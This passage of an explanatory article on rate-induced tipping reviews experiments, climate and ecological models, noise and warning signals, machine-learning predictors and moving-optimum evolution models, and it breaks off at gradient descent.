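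More accurate measurements help less than they would with a single critical rate. In the Hénon map, a standard two-variable model of chaos, Wang and colleagues estimate that the critical rates form a fractal of dimension 0.657. Knowing the rate ten times more accurately therefore reduces the share of rates with an uncertain outcome by a factor of only about 2.2, compared with 10 for a single critical rate.

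The uncertain range can also be very wide. In the third example, a periodic force on a pendulum grows from zero to a fixed strength. The first critical rate is about 0.040 and the last about 13.2, more than 300 times as high. The unpredictability comes from the boundary of the final basin. None of the three examples begins in a chaotic state, and the fractal pattern disappeared when Wang and colleagues chose a final state of the Hénon map whose basin had a smooth boundary.

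### When going slower helps

A sufficiently slow change along a stable path is still guaranteed to be safe. *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors* extends this guarantee to cycles. The guarantee holds even when the critical rates form a fractal, because there is always a lowest critical rate. In the pendulum example, every rate below about 0.040 is safe.

Slowing a change without bringing it below the lowest critical rate may achieve nothing, or may do harm. Stretching out a very short pulse, for example, can give a system enough time to tip. If conditions briefly cross a fold, a slow enough crossing always leads to tipping, so the overshoot must be fast to avoid it. Deciding whether to slow a change therefore requires knowing whether its path crosses a bifurcation and roughly where the lowest critical rate is.

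The usual search by halving always converges on a critical rate, but if there are several, it may not find the lowest. A safer method is to start with very slow changes and increase the rate in small steps, although even this can skip a narrow band of dangerous rates. For a cyclic system, each rate also needs testing from many phases of the cycle, because the outcome may depend as much on when the change begins as on how fast it happens.

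## Evidence from climate, ecology and engineering

Evidence for R-tipping in real systems is much more limited than the theory, because researchers can't control real systems as fully as mathematical models. In a model, they can start the system exactly at its equilibrium, run the same change at many speeds and stop changing the conditions at any point. They can do only some of this in a laboratory, and none of it with a past event.

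### What a clean demonstration needs

To show that the speed of a change alone tipped a system, an experimenter must apply the same change at several speeds, with the same starting and ending conditions in every run. The system must start at rest in its stable state. The experimenter must also take separate measurements with conditions held fixed at each level in between, to confirm that this state still exists and is stable. Without these measurements, the collapse could be ordinary B-tipping.

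Similarly, Synodinos, Karnatak and colleagues (2023), in *The rate of environmental change as an important driver across scales*, recommend that ecologists vary both the size and the duration of a change, and test many speeds instead of one very slow and one very fast one. Speed is size divided by duration, so an experimenter can double it by doubling the size or halving the duration. For example, instead of warming a tank by 4 °C in ten days, they could warm it by 8 °C in ten days or by 4 °C in five. If only the 8 °C warming kills the animals, its size is to blame, because both warmings have the same speed.

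The experimenter must also keep watching after the change ends. Hastings and colleagues note that ecosystems can respond slowly near a tipping point, so one already heading for another state may look healthy for some time. Waiting also shows whether a collapse is lasting or temporary.

Other conditions have more time to change during a slow run than during a fast one. This complicates the laboratory work on sound and combustion, which includes the most detailed experiments on rate-induced tipping.

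### Sound in a heated duct

*Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Tony, Subarna and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a duct that can be either quiet or very loud. Air flows through the metre-long duct past an electrically heated wire mesh. Sound waves disturb the flow of heat from the mesh, and the uneven heating in turn produces sound. If this feedback is strong enough, the sound grows into a large, regular oscillation. Similar oscillations can damage aircraft and rocket engines.

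The researchers first changed the heater power very slowly to find which states were stable. As the power rose, the duct stayed quiet up to about 828 watts and then became loud. As the power fell again, the duct stayed loud down to about 654 watts. Between these two levels, both states are stable, and an unstable oscillation of intermediate size separates them. This oscillation is the threshold below which sound fades and above which it grows. The threshold falls as the power rises, and at 828 watts even the slightest sound grows.

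Tony and colleagues then set the power to about 716 watts, played a tone through loudspeakers and switched the speakers off. At constant power, the sound faded. In another run, they raised the power to about 770 watts over about a third of a second, starting as soon as the speakers were off. The sound faded at first but then grew into the loud oscillation. They repeated this with tones of different strengths and looked for the slowest rise in power that made the duct loud for each one. This critical rate was lower for stronger tones.

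The power started and ended at the same levels in every run, so the experiment separates the effect of speed from the effect of power level. As a control, the researchers also raised the power between those levels without a tone, and the duct stayed quiet. This control matters because the final power was only about 58 watts below the level at which the quiet state usually became unstable, and that level varied between repeated measurements with a standard deviation of 31 watts.

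The experiment does not separate speed from starting conditions, because the duct becomes loud only if it starts with a sound in it. A simplified equation for the amplitude A of the sound shows why:

dA/dt = μA + A³ − A⁵

Here μ represents the heater power. As μ rises from −0.2 to −0.05, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.23. A sound with an amplitude of 0.4 starts below the threshold, but it will grow unless it fades below 0.23 by the end of the rise. It fades enough if μ rises by 0.003 per time unit, but not if μ rises by 0.02. The critical rate is about 0.0128 per time unit.

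In this model, raising the power slowly is safe because the sound has time to fade. Raising it instantly after the sound has faded would be just as safe. Tony and colleagues show that a sound that starts below the final threshold of 0.23 cannot tip the system, however fast the power rises.

The quiet state stays at A = 0, so a system that starts there cannot lag behind it. Only the threshold moves, as in Yoshioka's population model. The end-point definition therefore does not cover this effect either. Tony and colleagues call it "preconditioned" rate-induced tipping to distinguish it from the kind Ashwin and colleagues described.

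### A combustor with warming walls

In a later experiment that needed no loudspeakers, Pavithran, Midhun and Sujith (2022) burned gas in a turbulent combustor and steadily increased the air flow (*Tipping in complex systems under fast variations of parameters*). They measured the flow by its Reynolds number, which here rises in proportion to the mass of air and fuel passing through each second. The Reynolds number rose from 13,000 to about 21,500 in every run, at rates between 35 and 141 per second.

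When the Reynolds number rose by 42 per second, the run took 200 seconds and the pressure in the combustor fluctuated only weakly. At 106 per second, the run took 80 seconds, and the pressure suddenly began to oscillate with an amplitude of about 8,000 pascals. Across all runs, the oscillation appeared only when the Reynolds number rose by more than about 60 per second. The faster the Reynolds number rose, the lower it was when the oscillation began.

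Wall temperature changed as well as the flow, which complicates what looks like a textbook critical rate. Each run started with the walls at room temperature, and they became much hotter in the slow runs because the flame burned for longer. To test whether this mattered, the researchers cut off the fuel during oscillations and found that the sound died away faster when the walls were hotter. The slow runs therefore ended with the same flow as the fast ones but with more damping.

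Pavithran and colleagues explain the critical rate by how fast two parameters rise relative to each other. More air strengthens the driving of the oscillation, while hotter walls strengthen the damping. In their model, the quiet state becomes unstable when driving exceeds damping. If damping rises by 0.18 per time unit, the system tips when driving rises by 1 per time unit, but when driving rises by only 0.1, it stays below the damping and the system does not tip.

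If wall temperature counts as an outside condition, this is B-tipping. The fast runs pass through combinations of strong flow and cool walls where the quiet state is unstable, and the slow runs avoid them. In that case, the experiment separates the effect of speed from that of flow strength, but not from that of wall temperature.

The walls could instead count as part of the system, since the flame heats them. They would then be a slow variable that lags behind the flow, like the carbon store in the compost bomb, a comparison Pavithran and colleagues also make. This would be R-tipping only if the combustor were quiet at every flow in the range once its walls had finished warming. The experiment does not establish this, because the walls were still warming during the runs. Holding the flow at several levels until the wall temperature settled would test it. Preheating the walls to the same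 temperature before each run, and keeping them there, would show whether how fast the flow changes has any effect of its own.

Pavithran and colleagues recommend testing engines at the fastest throttle change the engines are likely to face, because a slow test could miss a dangerous oscillation. This advice holds under either interpretation.

Faster change can also delay a transition. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) steadily increased the heater voltage in a similar duct until the power was well past about 600 watts, the level at which the quiet state becomes unstable. The loud oscillation was delayed more when the voltage rose faster. At 120 millivolts per second, it began about 470 watts past that level. In faster runs, the duct was still quiet when the power reached its limit of 1,152 watts, and the oscillation began only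 afterwards. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) reports a similar delay over 100 repeated ramps.

These experiments had the same outcome at every speed, and only the timing changed. They are cases of delayed B-tipping, so a tipping point that shifts with the speed of change is not in itself evidence of R-tipping.

### Living populations

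Experiments with bacteria show that the speed of environmental change also affects living populations, but they don't show that it causes R-tipping. Synodinos and colleagues describe one experiment in which bacteria that warmed slowly grew better in the short term, while those that warmed quickly survived better in the long term. In another, bacteria were given rising doses of an antibiotic, and when the dose rose too fast, some mutations that could have helped them survive never appeared.

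The bacteria evolved during both experiments. This makes it hard to say whether a stable state persisted, because the conditions a population can tolerate depend on which mutations it has acquired. A slow change also gives a population more generations to adapt, so the duration of a run matters, as it did for the combustor's walls.

Laboratory yeast may be a better starting point. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* describes yeast populations whose stable states and collapse point the researchers mapped by experiment. These populations collapsed because conditions passed a critical level, but an experimenter could use the same kind of map to test for R-tipping by keeping conditions within the range where the population is known to survive and varying only how fast they change.

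Synodinos and colleagues outline a similar experiment for a predator and its prey. Researchers would first find the temperatures at which both species can coexist, then warm them at different speeds within that range. Synodinos and colleagues also cite a model of microscopic algae by van der Bolt and van Nes that could be tested in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a culture growing under controlled conditions. The algae in the model grow best at moderate light and die out if the light increases too quickly.

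### The Atlantic overturning circulation

Detailed simulations provide the next best evidence for systems too large for a laboratory. Most of this work concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north from the tropics. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from melting ice or extra rain makes the surface water less dense, so it sinks less readily and the circulation weakens.

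In Stocker and Schmittner's 1997 study, the circulation shut down permanently when carbon dioxide rose to 750 parts per million over about a century. A slower rise to the same concentration did not shut it down, which shows that the circulation can still operate at that level. However, the model represented the ocean in much less detail than current climate models do.

In 2021, Johannes Lohmann and Peter Ditlevsen added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a more detailed ocean model. Even a small increase could make the circulation collapse if it happened fast enough. They found no sharply defined critical rate, because the model's ocean is chaotic and small differences at the start could change the outcome. Ritchie and colleagues describe the boundary between survival and collapse in this model as apparently fractal, like the boundaries Wang and colleagues later found in much simpler systems.

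A weaker circulation at the end of a fast change is not enough to show tipping, because a faster change increases the lag even in systems that cannot tip. If the lag leaves the circulation stronger than its new equilibrium, a fast change can even make the initial weakening look smaller. The test is to hold the carbon dioxide or the flow of fresh water at its final level long enough to see whether the circulation recovers. If it does, the fast change caused only a temporary weakening, however deep. The shutdown in Stocker and Schmittner's model was permanent, so it is the clearer of the two cases.

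Ritchie and colleagues reproduce the permanent kind of collapse in a much simpler model, which divides the world's oceans into a few large boxes. They increase the flow of fresh water from zero to the same final level at three speeds. The circulation weakens slightly but keeps going when the increase is slow, and stops when it is fast.

The box model also shows the cause. On a plot of saltiness in the North Atlantic against saltiness in the tropical Atlantic, the basin of the working circulation at the final level is a closed region bounded by an unstable cycle. The original state lies outside this region. At the critical rate, the circulation settles on the unstable cycle instead of recovering or stopping.

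### Plants, power grids and other simple models

Ritchie and colleagues also find an old state outside the new basin in a model of plants and herbivores. Plants grow faster, as they might with more carbon dioxide, while herbivores die sooner, as they might in hotter weather. Throughout these changes, the model has one stable state in which both survive and another with only plants.

The herbivores survive and even increase slightly if the change is slow, but die out if it is fast. Ritchie and colleagues plot the amounts of plants and herbivores against each other, with a curve marking the edge of the basin in which both survive. The change moves this curve past the original state.

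Their power-grid model describes how voltage responds to demand for electricity. At high enough demand, the normal state disappears and the grid blacks out, which is B-tipping. Ritchie and colleagues keep demand below this level. The grid copes with the increase if it is slow enough, but all three of the faster increases they show cause a blackout if demand then stays high. If demand falls back again as fast as it rose, the outcome depends on the speed:

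| Speed of the rise and fall | Demand stays high | Demand falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Blackout | Blackout |
| Faster | Blackout | Voltage drops, then recovers |
| Fastest | Blackout | No noticeable disruption |

The temporary drop in the middle row happens because the model has many copies of its normal state, which differ only in the phase angle, which describes the timing of the alternating current. The grid slips by one full turn to the next copy, and the voltage falls during the slip. This is reversible tipping, since the grid ends up working as before.

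The blackout itself is less realistic. In the equations, the voltage falls to minus infinity, and Ritchie and colleagues stop it at zero. The model can show how a grid leaves its normal state, but it is little use for studying what happens afterwards.

Synodinos and colleagues describe a model of a coral reef in which fish eat algae that compete with corals. Removing a certain number of fish quickly causes the remaining fish to die out, and the algae then replace the corals. Removing the same number slowly does not, because the fish have time to recover by feeding on the algae. In *Tipping mechanisms in a carbon cycle model* (2024), a fast enough rise in the rate at which carbon dioxide enters the system pushes it from a steady state into a repeating cycle. The researchers wanted to show that this can happen and did not try to find the exact critical rate.

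These simple models meet nearly every requirement of a clean demonstration, because the modeller controls all the conditions and can check that the stable state still exists at each level. But they cannot establish whether real reefs, grids or grasslands behave like the equations. Ritchie and colleagues describe their models as relatively simple and their patterns of change as idealised, and they present the results as qualitative behaviour, not predictions.

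### Reading past events as R-tipping

The British electricity grid came close to a blackout in 1990 when England's World Cup semi-final ended. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that this was "arguably the result of R-tipping effects". The grid's operators had prepared for high demand after the match, but not for extra time and penalties. In this account, the problem was the speed of the increase in demand rather than its peak, because the operators had too little time to react.

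This interpretation is plausible, but there was no slower surge to the same peak for comparison. The grid also did not black out, so the event was at most a near miss. The mechanism differs from the one in the power-grid model, where the grid's voltage and phase fail to keep up with demand. In 1990, the operators struggled to keep up. They could count as part of the system, but the model does not include them.

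Many coral reefs in the Caribbean did collapse, and seaweed took them over after years of pollution and overfishing. Synodinos and colleagues recount an explanation by Scheffer and colleagues, in which a hurricane released a burst of nutrients and the seaweed grew faster than sea urchins could eat it. Only the burst of nutrients was a fast change in conditions. Pollution and overfishing had already moved the reefs closer to a bifurcation, and a disease that killed many of the urchins was a shock to the state itself. Synodinos and colleagues acknowledge this mix of causes but still attribute the final shift to how fast the seaweed grew.

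Such mixtures are probably normal. Hastings and colleagues expect real cases of tipping to combine features of several of the idealised mechanisms.

### Does the evidence come from models built to tip?

Most of the positive results come from models, and many of the modellers were looking for R-tipping. Synodinos and colleagues reviewed 27 ecological studies, with 34 results between them, that tested the effect of the rate of change. Modelling studies were the most likely to report tipping. Every model of a whole community of species did so, while laboratory and field studies had mixed results. The reviewers suggest that the difference may reflect a bias in theoretical work. For example, many models couple a fast process to a slow one, which makes tipping more likely.

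The review cannot show how large the bias is. Synodinos and colleagues warn that their sample is very small, and their results changed as it grew. In an earlier version with 22 studies, the best predictor of tipping was whether a study concerned single organisms, populations, communities or ecosystems, and the type of study did not help predict the outcome. When they added five more studies, the type of study became the strongest predictor.

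The review also counts a system as tipping if it fails to track its equilibrium. This criterion is looser than the end-point definition, so some of the positive results might be large temporary lags.

Ritchie and colleagues answer the suspicion about models by arguing that the condition that makes R-tipping possible is common. They find this condition, basin instability, in all three of their main models, which describe an ecosystem, an ocean and a power grid and otherwise have little in common.

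The power-grid model is the strongest support for this reply. It dates from the late 1980s, more than twenty years before R-tipping had a name, so nobody built it to show the effect. The plant-herbivore model is weaker support because it comes from the 2008 paper in which Scheffer and colleagues proposed their critical-rate hypothesis. However, it does not depend on a delicate adjustment. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found R-tipping in their plant-herbivore model when plant growth alone increased, whereas the ice-albedo climate model could tip only if two coefficients changed together.

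Even so, three models cannot show how common basin instability is in nature, and Ritchie and colleagues chose changes large enough to produce it. Whether a change is fast enough to cause tipping also depends on how quickly the real system recovers, which modellers have to measure or assume. A power grid may recover in seconds, and engineers can measure that time. The Atlantic circulation takes decades or centuries, and direct measurements do not go back far enough to test a model's critical rate.

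## Noise, warning signs and prediction

Real systems fluctuate. A system that lags behind its moving equilibrium is closer to the edge of its basin, so a smaller fluctuation can push it out. Noise can therefore tip a system at rates well below the critical rate calculated without noise.

### How lag and noise combine

In the quadratic example with steady drift, a noise term √(2D) dW makes the ball jitter around its resting place. The variance of its position is about D/k, where D sets the strength of the noise and k is the rate at which the ball recovers from small displacements.

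With μ = 1 and D = 0.03, a ball in a motionless landscape typically strays by 0.12 units, and the hilltop is 2 units away, about 16 times as far. As calculated earlier, drift at three quarters of the critical speed halves both this distance and the speed of recovery. The ball then typically strays by 0.17 units, and the point of no return is 1 unit away, only about 6 times as far.

The average waiting time for an escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for weak noise, gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ time units in the motionless landscape and about 1,600 in the drifting one.

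A shift that starts and stops leaves the ball in this exposed position only briefly. Ritchie and Sieber estimate the probability of tipping during such a shift by adding up the risk of escape at each moment. In their simulations of a 6-unit shift, the probability rises with the speed of the shift and the strength of the noise. It reaches about 70 per cent at the critical rate with D = 0.2, the strongest noise they tried.

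The approximation works best for long, gentle shifts and fails above about 84 per cent of the critical rate. Above that rate, even the noise-free path passes through a stretch where neighbouring paths move apart, and the moment-by-moment calculation lags behind the changing spread of the runs.

In *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, Katherine Slyman and Christopher Jones compared the combined effect of noise and rate with the effect of each alone. They ran 3,000 simulations with noise, each lasting 30 time units, of a 3-unit shift at three quarters of the critical rate. The system tipped in 193 of them. It would not have tipped in any without noise, and according to their formula, the same noise without the shift would take more than 10⁵¹ time units on average to tip it.

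They also prove that, at every rate up to the critical one, there is a direct noisy route from the old valley floor to the new hilltop. This route passes halfway between valley floor and hilltop when the shift is fastest, and the runs that tipped clustered around it. The route's "action" measures how much the noise must push against the system's natural motion. The action is 5.33 if the ball escapes before or after the shift, but only 0.68 during a shift at three eighths of the critical rate and 0.05 at three quarters. The probability of escape depends exponentially on the action, so even a shift below the critical rate can make escape by noise much more likely.

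### Why fluctuations grow before a bifurcation

The usual warning signs of tipping come from critical slowing down, the weakening recovery that precedes many bifurcations. As a valley flattens, the ball takes longer to return after each random kick. The effects of the kicks therefore accumulate, which increases the variance. Successive measurements also become more alike, which increases the correlation between them, called autocorrelation.

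Near a stable equilibrium, the variance is D/k and the autocorrelation is e^(−kΔt), where Δt is the time between measurements. In the quadratic example, k falls from 2 to 0.2 as μ falls from 1 to 0.01, so the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation between measurements half a time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can detect both changes without knowing the equations.

These signs have limits even for B-tipping. In Pavithran and Sujith's heated-duct experiments, autocorrelation rose well before the loud oscillation began, but variance rose only around when it began. The faster they increased the heater voltage, the less warning they had, and at very fast rates there may be too little time to act.

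Past collapses are also a biased test of warning signs because, as Ritchie and Sieber point out, a researcher who looks only at records that end in a collapse has selected the data by their outcome. They cite Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, who found more false positives in simulated systems that had changed state purely by chance.

### Why R-tipping may give no such sign

In the quadratic example, if λ is the only thing that changes, the landscape has the same k at every fixed λ. The variance and autocorrelation measured at each fixed λ would also be the same, so you couldn't tell from them that a fast change between those levels could tip the system.

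During the change, the warning signs depend on the shape of the valley's side. In the quadratic example, a lagging ball recovers more slowly, so its fluctuations grow. If the pull instead increased in proportion to distance all the way to the edge, a lagging ball would recover as quickly as one on the valley floor, and variance and autocorrelation would stay constant until it reached the edge.

The absence of warning signs is weak evidence about the cause of a collapse. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no rise in variance before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and concluded that noise had caused them. The lack of a rise counts against a slow approach to a bifurcation, but it does not by itself rule out rate-induced tipping.

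### A warning that comes late

Ritchie and Sieber calculated both warning signs for the quadratic example during a 3-unit shift at 94 per cent of the critical rate. They chose weak noise, D = 0.008, so that escape was very unlikely except during the shift. About 36 per cent of runs tipped. Both signs rose, but the autocorrelation had only just begun to increase when the landscape was moving fastest, and the variance increased noticeably only after that.

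The delay occurs because how well the ball recovers depends on its position, not on the current speed of the landscape. Nearby runs converge while the ball is on the valley side of the halfway point and move apart once it is past that point. In the noise-free run at this rate, the ball reaches the halfway point almost exactly when the shift is fastest and stays beyond it for about two time units. Fluctuations grow during this period, while the shift is already slowing.

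The escape is also delayed, because the ball stays near the hilltop for a while, and longer when the noise is weaker. In this example, escapes were most frequent about 1.5 time units after the fastest drift, so Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the signs can still give advance warning.

That warning would be of limited use to someone who controls the speed of the change. By the time escapes are most frequent, the shift is more than 99 per cent complete, so slowing the rest would have almost no effect. Preventing the escape would require pushing the system back towards the valley or reversing the conditions.

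### Predictors trained on simulations

Variance and autocorrelation also rise in many runs that recover, because the same shift carries every run up the slope. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, therefore trained neural networks to distinguish runs that tip from runs that recover. They used three simulated systems: the quadratic example, a moving cycle and the compost bomb. In each system, conditions changed identically in every run, at a rate too slow to cause tipping without noise, and only the noise differed.

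Neither variance nor autocorrelation distinguished the runs that tipped from those that did not. In the quadratic example, the networks were about 60 per cent accurate 100 time steps before tipping and 95 per cent accurate 10 steps before, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ten steps is only a fifth of the system's relaxation time, so the most accurate predictions came very late.

A predictor that is highly accurate on equal numbers of tipping and non-tipping runs can still give many false alarms when tipping is rare. If it is right about 95 per cent of each kind of run, but only one run in a hundred tips, about five in six of its alarms will be false.

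The networks often worked at rates that were not in their training data. For the moving cycle, they worked only near the training rate until Huang and colleagues added training examples from the other two systems. A more serious limitation is that Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each interval before tipping and cut every record at a known distance from the event, which someone monitoring a real system would not know. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) removes the need to know this distance for simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation in which noise, rate and bifurcation act together.

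Two methods from 2026 aim to cover more than one kind of tipping. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents TipPFN, a model trained on about 3.7 million synthetic prediction tasks, all involving bifurcations. Without retraining, the model can also use a few earlier runs of the system, labelled with how close they were to the critical point.

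Sevinchan and colleagues tested it on four simulated systems with R-tipping, a mechanism its training did not include. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen tipping run as riskier than a randomly chosen non-tipping run. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the method tends to rate the non-tipping runs as riskier.

| Simulated system | TipPFN, no example runs | TipPFN, two example runs | Huang and colleagues' method | Rising variance |
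|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic example | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Moving cycle | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Compost bomb | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Atlantic box model | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Without example runs, TipPFN does worse than guessing on two of the four systems, so what it learned about bifurcations does not transfer reliably to R-tipping. Two example runs help greatly on three systems, but someone monitoring a real system that has never tipped would have no record of a collapse to provide.

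The comparison with the older networks is also uneven. Those networks need at least 500 time steps of data, so Sevinchan and colleagues stretched or padded shorter records. TipPFN had access to additional variables that responded to the changing conditions, and Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage comes from this information.

The other method, in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, fits a linear model to quantities calculated from both the system's state and the changing outside conditions, then measures the model's error in predicting the next step. The paper proves that this error must grow if the model fails to capture enough of the equilibrium's movement. In simulations of the quadratic example, a moving cycle and an Atlantic box model, the error separated tipping from non-tipping runs better than variance or autocorrelation,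 which also rose in runs that did not tip.

In these tests, however, conditions changed twice as fast in the tipping runs as in the other runs for the first two systems, and 3.4 times as fast for the third. A method that receives the conditions as input could score well partly by detecting the faster change. Huang and colleagues set a harder task by giving every run the same change in conditions.

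A test on a full climate model avoids this problem but has very few cases. In ten runs of a NASA model under the same emissions scenario, the Atlantic circulation stayed relatively strong in eight and weakened markedly in two. The prediction error rose earlier and further in those two, most clearly around 2150. The researchers used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the outside condition because an earlier study of the same runs had linked it to the weakening, but someone making a forecast would have to choose the right variable in advance.

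Both 2026 methods have also been tested on real data, but none of these data come from an established case of R-tipping. The Koopman method gave informative signals before a 1996 power blackout, the start of vibration in a replica of human vocal folds, and an ancient change in climate. TipPFN scored close to chance on epileptic seizures and a thermoacoustic experiment, but 0.83 on the extinction of water-flea populations when it had two example runs. Huang and colleagues tested their networks only on simulations. The false-alarm rates of all these methods for real R-tipping are therefore unknown.

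The Koopman method's error is also hard to interpret without comparable runs that did not tip. It can even stay at zero while a system stops tracking its equilibrium, if the fitted model describes the dynamics perfectly.

### Measuring the lag

Huang and colleagues suspect that their networks detect how far a system is from equilibrium. An observer who can estimate where the equilibrium is could measure this distance, called the lag, directly and without knowing the equations of motion.

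One way to measure a system's lag behind its moving equilibrium is to hold conditions at several fixed levels beforehand, let the system settle at each, and record where it comes to rest. These records map the equilibrium's position, and the lag during a later change is the system's distance from the mapped position. Another way is to pause the change partway. If the system is still in its basin, it will move towards the current equilibrium, and the distance it covers is the lag it had built up. But the pause may come too late if the system has already left the basin.

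The size of the lag tells an observer little without knowledge of how strongly the system recovers. Under steady drift, a lag larger than the equilibrium's speed multiplied by the relaxation time suggests that the pull toward equilibrium is weakening relative to the distance as the system falls behind. But a system whose pull stays proportional to distance up to the edge of its basin of attraction would give no such warning.

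An observer also cannot use lag to detect a basin boundary that is moving towards a stationary equilibrium, as in the heated duct. The observer would have to estimate the boundary's position as well, for instance by finding how large a disturbance the system can absorb.

Experimenters can make these measurements on a duct or a laboratory population because they can hold conditions fixed and disturb the system repeatedly. Nobody can hold the Atlantic's conditions fixed for centuries to see where the circulation settles, so any estimate of how far it lags behind its equilibrium has to rely on a model to locate that equilibrium.

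## Evolving populations and learning algorithms that follow a moving optimum

In some systems, the moving equilibrium is an optimum. Natural selection raises a population's fitness, and a learning algorithm reduces its error. The pull towards the optimum depends on how steeply fitness or error changes with distance from it.

### A population that follows its optimum

Suppose a trait, such as body size, has a best value that shifts as the climate warms. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this moving-optimum model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) describes a version in which an individual whose trait is x units from the optimum survives with probability exp(−x²/2ω²). The larger ω is, the more slowly survival falls with distance from the optimum. Each individual has b offspring,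 so the population can replace itself if average survival is at least 1/b.

In each generation, selection moves the average trait a fraction s of the way to the optimum:

s = V_G/(V_G + V_S)

V_G is the genetic variance, the part of the variation in the trait that offspring can inherit. V_S is ω² plus the variance that comes from other causes, and a large V_S means weak selection. If the optimum moves κ units per generation, the population settles at

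lag = κ/s

This is the lag formula of the linear model, with s as the restoring rate. The fastest change the population can survive is approximately

κ_c ≈ V_G √(2 ln b / V_S)

With b = 2, ω = 3, V_G = 0.5 and a non-genetic variance of 1, the population closes just under 5 per cent of the gap in each generation. If the optimum moves 0.1 units per generation, the lag is 2.1 units and the population produces 50 per cent more survivors than it needs to replace itself. At 0.2 units per generation, the lag approaches 4.2 units and each generation leaves only 80 per cent as many survivors as the last. The formula gives a critical rate of 0.19. A direct calculation gives 0.17 because it also includes the survival lost to individual variation around the average.

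The critical rate arises here as it does in the linear model with a tipping radius, except that the modeler doesn't have to choose the radius. It is the lag at which births no longer replace deaths, 3.6 units in this example. The average trait never tips, since its lag levels off however fast the optimum moves, but the population dies out if the lag levels off above this radius.

When the optimum moves 0.2 units per generation, the lag takes about 40 generations to reach 3.6. Until then, surplus offspring keep the population at its full size. Bürger and Krall note that the decline that follows is typically much shorter than this first phase, so counting individuals would give little warning.

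A population can survive a larger lag if it is brief. After a sudden shift of 5 units, the example population shrinks for seven generations, to about 13 per cent of its original size, and then recovers. A population of 10,000 would probably survive this, but one of 20 probably would not. If the optimum took 25 generations to move the same 5 units, the lag would peak at about 3 and the population would not shrink. But if the optimum kept moving at that speed, the population would eventually die out. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that a population that falls behind an optimum that keeps moving gets no chance to catch up.

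Bürger and Krall estimate that even large populations are unlikely to survive for long if the optimum moves by about 10 per cent of the trait's standard deviation per generation. Mild random fluctuations in the optimum can shorten the expected survival time by a factor of ten or more. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* reports broadly similar results from more recent simulations, in which traits changed by a median of 5.6 per cent of a standard deviation per generation and the median time to extinction was 141 generations.

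### When selection weakens with distance

These formulas assume that selection keeps getting stronger as a population falls further behind. Osmond and Klausmeier pointed out in 2017, in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment*, that all existing predictions of critical rates effectively made this assumption.

*Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* (Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the alternative with an example in which the birth rate follows a bell curve around the optimum and the death rate is constant. With the paper's parameter values, a population that lags the optimum by x grows at rate e^(−x²/2) − 0.1, and selection moves it towards the optimum at speed xe^(−x²/2).

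| Lag | Pull towards the optimum | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.09 |

The pull peaks at a lag of 1, so the population cannot keep up with an optimum that moves faster than about 0.61. The traditional formula, fitted to the same curve near its peak, gives a limit of 1.34. The population is still growing at more than half its maximum rate when it reaches the tipping point, so a healthy growth rate does not mean that it is safe.

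Slowing the change may come too late. A population already 2 units behind starts to catch up only if the optimum slows to below 0.27, less than half the speed it could have followed from the start. Klausmeier and colleagues warn of this effect and add that such tipping points are hard to detect in advance.

The pull rises and then falls, as in the quadratic example, but here the system has no hilltop when the optimum is held still, so selection always pulls the population back towards the optimum, however weakly. Only extinction makes the loss permanent. After a sudden shift of 3 units, births exceed deaths again within about 11 time units. After a shift of 5 units, this would take more than 10,000 time units, and the population would shrink by almost 10 per cent in nearly every one. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* models a population that has to migrate instead of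 evolving and faces a threshold even when its habitat stands still.

Whether a population survives can also depend on its size. In another model that Klausmeier and colleagues describe, crowding makes a poorly suited trait more deadly. Selection is then stronger in a large population, which keeps the lag small and the population large. With their parameter values, a large population can follow an optimum moving at speeds up to about 2.24, while a very small one dies out at speeds above 1.34. Between these speeds, a temporary fall in numbers can lead to extinction.

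How often this happens in nature is unknown. The tipping point depends on the shape of the fitness curve far from the optimum, and Klausmeier and colleagues say there is little evidence about that shape. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) still presents evolutionary tipping points as a theoretical result.

More genetic variance would let a population evolve faster, but it would also scatter individuals around the optimum, which lowers their average fitness. Klausmeier and colleagues conclude that populations with an intermediate amount of genetic variance are the most likely to persist. A similar trade-off applies to learning algorithms.

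### How the learning rate changes the critical speed

Most machine-learning models learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the model's error on its training data, and each step moves the parameters downhill on the loss. The learning rate, η, sets how far the parameters move for a given slope. If the data change, the loss function changes too, and the algorithm has to follow a moving minimum.

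In the quadratic example, the learning rate multiplies the pull of the landscape but not the speed v at which the landscape moves:

dy/dt = η(y² − μ) + v

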